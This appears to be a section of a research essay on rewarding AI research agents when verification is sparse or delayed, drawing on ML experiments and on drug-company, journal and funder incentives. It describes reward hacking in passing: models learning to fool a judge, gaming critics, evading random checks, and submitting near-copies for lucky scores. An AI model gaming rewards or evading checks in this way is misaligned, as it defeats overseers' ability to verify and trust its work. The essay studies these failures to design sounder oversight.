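Disagreement between overseers can help, because one may fund the kind of proposal another rejects. Lakkaraju and colleagues used such disagreements between human decision makers to evaluate algorithms. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when experts consistently make the same choice, a model trained on the observed outcomes has to extrapolate to the cases they never select. If a laboratory's overseers all reject an unfamiliar kind of project, random trials like those that keep forecasters honest would provide the missing results.

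### How much a single result can teach

Learning whether a project succeeded or failed provides little information. It provides one bit if both outcomes are equally likely. When 20 percent of projects succeed, a result provides 0.72 bits on average, so 100 checks provide at most 72 bits, which is what a computer typically uses to store nine letters. When only 2 percent succeed, the average falls to 0.14 bits per result.

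Some checks give even less information about the idea. In Si and colleagues' experiment, an idea scored 0 if its code failed to run. In the mathematics area, 84 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when Claude wrote the code, but only 42 percent did when GPT-5 wrote it. With GPT-5 writing the code, more than half of the rewards would have given no information about whether the idea worked.

Measured scores contain more information than a pass or fail. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained two critic models to predict whether a change to a machine-learning program would improve it. They then kept training the critics during a search for better programs on four tasks. One method rewarded a critic only for a correct verdict. The other showed the actual scores to a second copy of the critic and trained the first copy to imitate the second's word-by-word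 predictions. Learning from scores led to better programs than no further learning in all eight comparisons, while learning from verdicts did so in four. Bai and colleagues suggest that the limited information in right-or-wrong rewards partly explains the difference, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

Training in groups wastes some of this information, because a group whose outputs all receive the same reward does not change the policy. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the requests that produce such groups "zero-variance prompts". If each project has a 20 percent chance of success, all eight in a group will fail 17 percent of the time. If the chance is 2 percent, all eight will fail 85 percent of the time, and the laboratory will have paid for eight experiments without changing the policy.

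Scattering checks across groups makes useful comparisons even rarer. Suppose the developer trains only on checked results, with q at 0.1 and a 20 percent success rate. If the developer checked proposals at random, about 7 percent of groups would have both a verified success and a verified failure. If the developer checked every proposal in one group out of ten, about 8 percent of groups would have both, and each comparison would use eight results instead of two or three.

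Several methods try to avoid groups from which the model learns nothing. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) generates a few answers to each problem and moves on if all seem likely to pass or all seem likely to fail, leaving more of the budget for other problems. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) predicts the success rate for each problem and then distributes attempts to reduce noise in the update. Both ideas suit mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately. When a replication takes 90 days, waiting for a few results before ordering the rest would add another 90 days.

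### Choosing what to check

A laboratory can also reduce noise by checking proposals more often when their results are harder to predict. Zrnic and Candès let the chance of a check vary from case to case and replace q in the formula with each case's chance. They recommend making that chance proportional to the expected size of the prediction's error. In their experiments, the largest saving was more than 80 percent of the measurements that a standard method without predictions would have needed.

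In the earlier example, the better overseers knew that half the proposals would fail and gave the rest a 40 percent chance of succeeding. Checking 10 percent of all proposals produced a variance of 1.24. Checking 20 percent of the uncertain half and none of the half known to fail would take the same number of checks and reduce the variance to 0.64.

But this works only if the overseers are right about which proposals are hopeless. If they are wrong, no check will correct them. An AI researcher could also avoid checks by making overseers certain that a project would succeed. The laboratory should therefore keep a small chance of checking even the predictions it trusts. If it checked 2 percent of the apparently hopeless proposals and 18 percent of the others, the variance would be 0.71, only slightly higher than 0.64, and it could still discover mistakes.

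Bai and colleagues used their critics in a similar way to train models that propose ideas, but without this safeguard. A critic judged each idea 16 times. If at least 13 verdicts agreed, they determined the reward. Otherwise, the system ran the experiment. Before the critic judged an idea, a separate model summarised the programs in neutral terms, leaving out the proposer's arguments for the idea.

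Each run had a budget of 10,000 experiments. Testing every idea used up the budget in about 40 updates. With the critic, the system tested only 36.3 percent of ideas, so the same budget lasted about 110 updates. On a set of machine-learning tasks, the smaller of the two proposing models scored an average of 25.2 after training with the critic and 19.6 after training with every idea tested. The larger one scored 24.6 with the critic and 19.3 with every idea tested.

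These gains are substantial, but the budget leaves out the roughly 28,000 executed examples that Bai and colleagues used to train and test the critics. Training each proposing model avoided about 18,000 experiments, so the method saves experiments only if a laboratory uses the critics more than once. On a benchmark, the rule for choosing what to run caught about 70 percent of the critic's errors, and the other 30 percent would have gone into the reward. A policy trained for longer could learn to produce ideas that the critic confidently misjudges.

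The best results to check are different when the aim is to find a good project rather than to train a policy. Bai and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro propose 16 ideas at a time and ran only the one the critic rated most likely to succeed. With 30 experiments per task, the smaller critic raised the average score from 38.8 to 41.5, while Gemini as its own critic raised it to 39.9. A laboratory looking for the best project should test the most promising ideas, but if it tests only those, it won't find out which of the others its critic underrated.

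### Training with few verified answers

Most experiments on training with few checks use problems with known answers, so researchers can hide most of the answers and compare the result with training on all of them. In place of a hidden answer, researchers often use a majority vote, which treats the model's most frequent answer as correct.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that training on majority votes at first improved three models' performance in mathematics, then made it collapse. When the majority was wrong, training rewarded wrong answers, which made later votes less accurate. When they left out the problems where the majority was wrong, training remained stable.

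They then tried correcting a limited number of votes. Correcting randomly chosen votes didn't prevent the collapse. Correcting the votes whose errors would change the update most helped most, but finding those votes requires knowing the answers. Their practical method therefore trains one classifier to predict which votes are reliable and another to predict which corrections would matter most. It keeps the reliable votes, gets true answers for those of the others where a correction would matter most, and drops the rest. With true answers for 20 percent of the problems, this method did consistently better than majority votes alone and came much closer to full supervision.

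Random checks may still be useful for research, even though random corrections failed. Wang and colleagues replaced wrong votes with true answers but didn't multiply the corrections by 1/q, so the errors they hadn't checked remained in the reward. None of these experiments tried multiplying by 1/q, which would remove this bias on average but add noise that could cause other problems.

Other groups report good results with even fewer answers. *TraPO* (2025) came close to full supervision with 10 percent of the labelled data, and Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *GeoMin* that they did better than full supervision with 10 percent of the annotations. Both methods use the known answers to help the model learn from problems without them. Research proposals without verified results are less useful for this, because agreement among a model's attempts is reasonable evidence that it has solved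 a sum correctly but poor evidence that it has predicted the result of an experiment.

A few verified answers can also stabilize training that relies on a judge model's approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded models based on a judge's opinion of their answers. At first this worked about as well as rewarding them using true answers, but under prolonged training the models learned to fool the judge. Mixing in a small number of true answers made the training stable.

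Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a judge built by the company they work for. They used true answers only before training, when they adjusted the judge's stated probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the judge's ratings alone. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for a model trained on the answer key. Random rewards produced no significant gain, so the improvement came from the judge's ratings.

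The judge was built on a model about 16 times as large as the one it was training, an advantage that overseers of a leading AI researcher may not have. The judge also did worse on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 28 percent chance of being correct, but only 17 percent were. The model trained with the judge reached 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for the one trained with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. Research proposals probably resemble these harder problems more than the easy ones. A laboratory could detect a bias of this size with 100 random checks, since 11 percentage points is about three times the typical error in an average over that many.

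## What happened when human organisations rewarded decisions or results?

Companies, journals and research funders have long had to choose between rewarding decisions and rewarding results, often for work that takes years to check. Their experience is harder to interpret than an experiment because an organisation that changes its rewards usually changes other things too. But these cases involve longer delays and larger stakes than the published experiments with trained models.

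### Counting candidate drugs

Drug companies make several decisions about a candidate drug before anyone knows whether it works. Phase I trials mainly test whether it is safe, usually in fewer than 30 people. Phase II trials, with up to a few hundred patients, also test whether it works, and Phase III trials may enrol thousands. The three phases cost an average of $15 million, $24 million and $86 million in 2000 dollars, according to figures cited in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004). A company that rewards its teams for moving candidates to the next phase uses something close to an acceptance reward, because the teams get credit before the next trial's results.

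AstraZeneca's review of its projects from 2005 to 2010 found that teams often advanced drugs because managers judged the teams by how many compounds they had in active testing (Krol, 2014, *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*).

By that measure, the company was doing well. In an interview with Jan Lundberg, an AstraZeneca research executive, Pharmafocus reported that a record 36 candidates had entered development in 2007, up from 22 the year before. AstraZeneca was also abandoning only 12 percent of the candidates it considered for clinical trials, compared with about 40 percent in 2000. The company credited earlier safety tests, but the figures are also consistent with teams abandoning fewer compounds because they gained from advancing them.

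Krol reports that an unusually high share of AstraZeneca's compounds passed Phase I, but that a disproportionate number then failed in Phase II. In 40 percent of the projects that ended because the drug didn't work, teams said they had lacked either clear evidence linking the drug's target to the disease or a well-validated animal model.

Many of the compounds were back-ups, meant to replace a lead candidate if it failed. Mene Pangalos, who joined from Pfizer in 2010 and ran early development, put their share at about half, according to pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*. The back-ups were often only minor variations on the lead. One project had seven, and all of them failed in preclinical tests because of the same safety problem. The AI agents in Arcadia's projects similarly submitted near-identical versions of their work, but they did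 so to try for a lucky score.

In 2011 AstraZeneca changed its strategy and began requiring teams to explain why a drug's target should matter in the disease. Managers also encouraged teams to look for biomarkers, which can show early whether a drug is having an effect, and for the patients most likely to benefit. The company reported in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that its success rate from choosing a candidate drug to completing Phase III rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016.

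Other changes could explain part of this increase. Pangalos was new, and so was the chief executive, Pascal Soriot. Soriot arrived in 2012, cut research further and concentrated on fields where he thought the company could compete. AstraZeneca also began moving its research to Cambridge. The figures come from the company's own employees. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) also cautions that they cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. Early evidence may be a poorer guide in newer areas of biology.

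The timing also makes the 19 percent difficult to interpret. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, cancer drugs took about two years to get from the start of Phase I to the start of Phase II, and about two more to reach Phase III. Few candidates chosen after 2011 could have completed Phase III by 2016, so the figure must largely combine the results of different drugs at different stages. Some of the drugs in the later stages would have entered development under the old system.

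A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more new drugs, either. A company would get about four successes from 100 candidates at a 4 percent success rate or from 21 candidates at 19 percent. AstraZeneca's early portfolio did shrink. Still, getting the same number of drugs from a fifth as many candidates would save a great deal of money.

AstraZeneca stopped rewarding volume and changed what teams had to show before a project could continue. It doesn't seem to have started rewarding results such as approved drugs, and most teams would have waited many years for such a reward. Its experience is therefore good evidence against rewarding the number of acceptances, but weak evidence for rewarding results. It also fits the idea that rewarding acceptance can work if overseers respond to the right evidence.

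### Companies with only one drug

Guedj and Scharfstein studied a different reason to keep a project going. If the managers of a small company abandon its only drug in development, they may lose their jobs or the value of their specialised knowledge, whereas a large company's managers can move on to another drug.

Suppose a Phase II trial costs I and succeeds with probability p. Success is worth X, and the company could sell the drug for A without running the trial. The company should run the trial if pX − I is at least A, but a manager who personally gains b from continuing will run it if pX − I + b is at least A. Using invented figures, if X is $200 million, I is $24 million and A is zero, the trial is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 12 percent. If b is $14 million, the manager will run it even if the chance is only 5 percent. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that b could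 also represent overoptimism.

The researchers tested this idea on 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies had taken into Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. They classed companies with annual revenue of $30 million or less as early-stage, and the table also divides these companies at $30 million in cash.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
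| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Reached Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, reached Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Early-stage companies took 61 percent of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45 percent for mature companies, but the early-stage companies' results there were worse. On average, tumours shrank in 6 percent of their patients, compared with 12 percent of the mature companies' patients. Most of the difference in advancement came from early-stage companies with plenty of cash. Companies with less cash have to convince outside investors, who don't share the manager's personal reasons for continuing.

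The small companies don't seem to have been taking bigger risks for bigger rewards. Their drugs were no more novel on average, and allowing for novelty and market size barely changed the results. The drugs they launched also sold less, averaging $13 million in the first year compared with $100 million for the mature companies' drugs, though the small companies had only seven launches.

Reluctance to stop can't be the whole explanation. If the cash-rich companies had started with equally good drugs and advanced more of them, at least as large a share of their original drugs should have reached Phase III. But only one of 41 did so within the time limits, compared with 22 of 139 at mature companies. The cash-rich companies may have had worse drugs from the start, or been less skilled at running trials. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, also reports that companies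 choose which compounds to advance partly on expected profits, so later success rates reflect those choices as well as the quality of the research.

AstraZeneca was a mature company with many drugs, so by this argument its managers should have been willing to drop weak ones, but its volume targets gave them a reason not to. An AI researcher with many possible projects would have the same reason to keep weak ones if it earned a reward for each acceptance. An AI researcher with only one project would be closer to the manager of a small company if it earned another reward each time overseers extended that project. In both cases, the developer could have someone other than the researcher decide when to stop.

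### Accepting a study before its results exist

Scientific journals provide better evidence about the effects of rewarding acceptance. Most journals decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, so authors gain from results that look striking. Because reviewers rarely repeat the work, the reward depends on reported rather than verified results.

*Practical routes to preregistration* describes Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the question and methods before the authors collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the authors follow the agreed methods. The authors can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, and must label any extra analyses as exploratory. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

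Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers, but in only 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

The gap may partly reflect different kinds of research, because studies were not randomly assigned to the two formats. Researchers may choose a Registered Report when they expect a negative result or doubt an earlier finding. *Registered Reports* (Nosek and Lakens, 2014) describes an early call for submissions that specifically requested replications of published studies. A sample with many replications of doubtful findings would contain fewer positive results even if all the researchers were equally honest.

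Still, the 96 percent is hard to explain without some selection. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. If every hypothesis were true and every study had 80 percent power, only 80 percent of the results would be positive. To reach 96 percent without selection, psychologists would have to be right almost every time and run studies that almost never missed an effect. It is much more likely that negative results went unpublished or that researchers adjusted their analyses or hypotheses until the results supported the hypotheses.

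Accepting studies in advance removes the gain from doing this, but authors still have to compete for acceptance. According to *Who needs registered reports?*, *BMC Biology* requires the question to be important enough for a broad readership, so its authors gain from making their question sound important. A detailed plan leaves less room for this kind of advocacy than a short pitch does.

The change doesn't seem to have made the research worse. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity. These ratings are opinions about published papers, so they don't show that the findings were more often correct.

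A laboratory could copy this design by setting an AI researcher's reward when it approves a plan, then giving the reward only if the logs confirm that the researcher followed the plan and reported everything. The AI researcher would have no reason to present a failed experiment as a success. But it would receive the same reward for an approved project with a 20 percent chance of success as for one with a 60 percent chance. The design is therefore better suited to questions where either answer is useful, such as whether a safety method survives further training, than to finding a method that works.

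### Giving scientists longer to succeed

Funders can also keep rewarding results but wait longer before judging them. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints investigators for five years, gives them freedom to change direction and is lenient at the first review. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) support particular projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance for failure.

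The comparison group consisted of NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and his co-authors weighted this group to resemble the HHMI investigators before their appointment, then compared how the two groups' work changed. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's total publications by 39 percent and publications among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as would be expected if they were taking more risks.

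Patience may not be the only cause. HHMI investigators also receive generous funding and a prestigious title, which could itself attract citations. The institute chooses people it expects to do well, and the weighting could adjust only for differences that appear in the records. Citations also measure a paper's influence rather than whether its findings are correct.

A trained policy could benefit from being judged over a longer period for a different reason. When Si and colleagues rewarded each research idea separately, their model settled on a few safe ones. In the earlier invented example, a safe idea was always worth 1, and a bold one had a 10 percent chance of being worth 5. If the developer rewarded only the best result from each set of 20 independent projects, a set of bold ideas would earn about 4.4 on average, while a set of safe ones would still earn 1. However, a single reward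 for 20 projects arrives later and makes it harder to tell which choices were good.

### Paying managers for decisions and returns

An organisation can reward both decisions and results. *Executive Pay with Observable Decisions* (Celentani, Loveira and Ruiz-Verdú, 2010), a working paper from the Spanish research foundation Fedea, examines when shareholders should pay a manager for a decision as well as for the returns it produces.

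In their model, a manager chooses between two options, each of which can succeed or fail. Shareholders know which option is more likely to succeed in general, but not which is better this time. The manager can find out more by investigating. Shareholders can't see that effort, but they can see the manager's choice and its result. The manager's pay can depend on both the choice and the result, while Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates earn money only for the decision.

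Celentani and colleagues prove that pay should depend on the decision whenever one option looks better in advance. If the manager can forecast both options equally well, the best contract pays more for choosing the one that looks worse, given the same result. The manager earns least if the better-looking option fails, more if the worse-looking option fails, still more if the better-looking option succeeds, and most if the worse-looking option succeeds.

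Rewarding a manager for choosing B can encourage investigation, even though B is usually the wrong choice. A manager who hasn't investigated would choose A, so choosing B is a sign of having investigated. Suppose A succeeds 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, independently of each other, and an investigation gives the right answer about each option 90 percent of the time. The manager should choose B only if the evidence favours B and counts against A. Investigating raises the chance of success from 60 to about 73 percent, so if success pays the manager 1, investigating is worth 0.126. A bonus of 0.07 for choosing B raises the value of investigating to 0.138.

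The bonus has to stay small, because above about 0.074 the manager would also choose B when the evidence was favourable for both options or unfavourable for both, even though A would then be more likely to succeed. A bonus of 0.1 would reduce the chance of success to 69 percent. That is still higher than without an investigation, but lower than with no bonus if the manager would have investigated anyway.

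The best contract is different when the manager can forecast one option much better than the other. The manager should then earn a fixed amount for choosing the less predictable option, somewhere between the pay for success and the pay for failure on the predictable one. For example, an AI researcher might earn 1 for a successful experiment, 0 for a failed one and 0.5 for an accepted piece of conceptual work. It would then propose the experiment only when it expected at least an even chance of success. But in the model, the manager's effort ends with the decision. An AI researcher would still have to do the conceptual work, and a fixed reward would give it no reason to do that well.

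Companies often pay managers for making a particular decision. Celentani and colleagues cite evidence that chief executives receive bonuses for buying other firms, even though acquisitions on average reduce the value of the buyer. Their model offers a possible justification, since a manager might otherwise pass up the few acquisitions worth making. They don't claim that actual bonuses follow this logic. Managers may already want a larger company or overestimate their own ability, in which case they need to be discouraged from buying. Powerful managers may also use acquisitions to justify higher pay. The model could be tested by checking its prediction that managers earn less after a failed acquisition than similar managers who succeeded without buying anything.

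The argument for mixing the two rewards depends partly on people disliking risk. Paying for decisions makes a manager's income less dependent on luck, so shareholders can pay less on average. Risk aversion doesn't apply to a policy in training, but random rewards slow its learning, so a developer has a similar reason to reduce the role of luck. A bonus for surprising proposals would also counter the pressure to agree with overseers. The developer would have to measure surprise against expectations recorded beforehand, or the AI researcher could earn the bonus by making an ordinary idea sound unusual.

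### From organisations to training

The effects of selection and measurement don't depend on human psychology. If a laboratory advances whatever scores well at an early stage, weaknesses missed at that stage will appear later, when they cost more to discover. If it rewards the number of accepted projects, it will reward near-copies as much as new ideas. Training could produce both problems faster than a company's culture does, because every update makes the rewarded behaviour more common. Verifying AI researchers' results also involves a delay, as it did at AstraZeneca, which could count its new drug candidates every year but had to wait much longer to learn which would become medicines.

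Findings that depend on people's careers are less likely to apply to AI models. Managers of a small drug company keep a failing project alive because they have something to lose when it ends. An AI model has no salary or specialised career to protect, so it should do the same only if its training rewards it for continuing projects or it has learned the habit from human writing. HHMI's patience may work partly because scientists worry less about their next job, and a longer review period would not give a model that relief.

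Reputation can restrain people even when their formal rewards are poorly designed. A scientist who invents a result risks losing colleagues' trust for decades, and many scientists would refuse to do it even if nobody could find out. Scientists who submitted Registered Reports already held these professional norms. A model may have learned similar norms, but further training that rewards acceptance could weaken them if breaking them helped to get proposals approved. But a developer can record every command an AI researcher runs and withhold the reward if the AI departs from its plan, which no journal can do with its authors.
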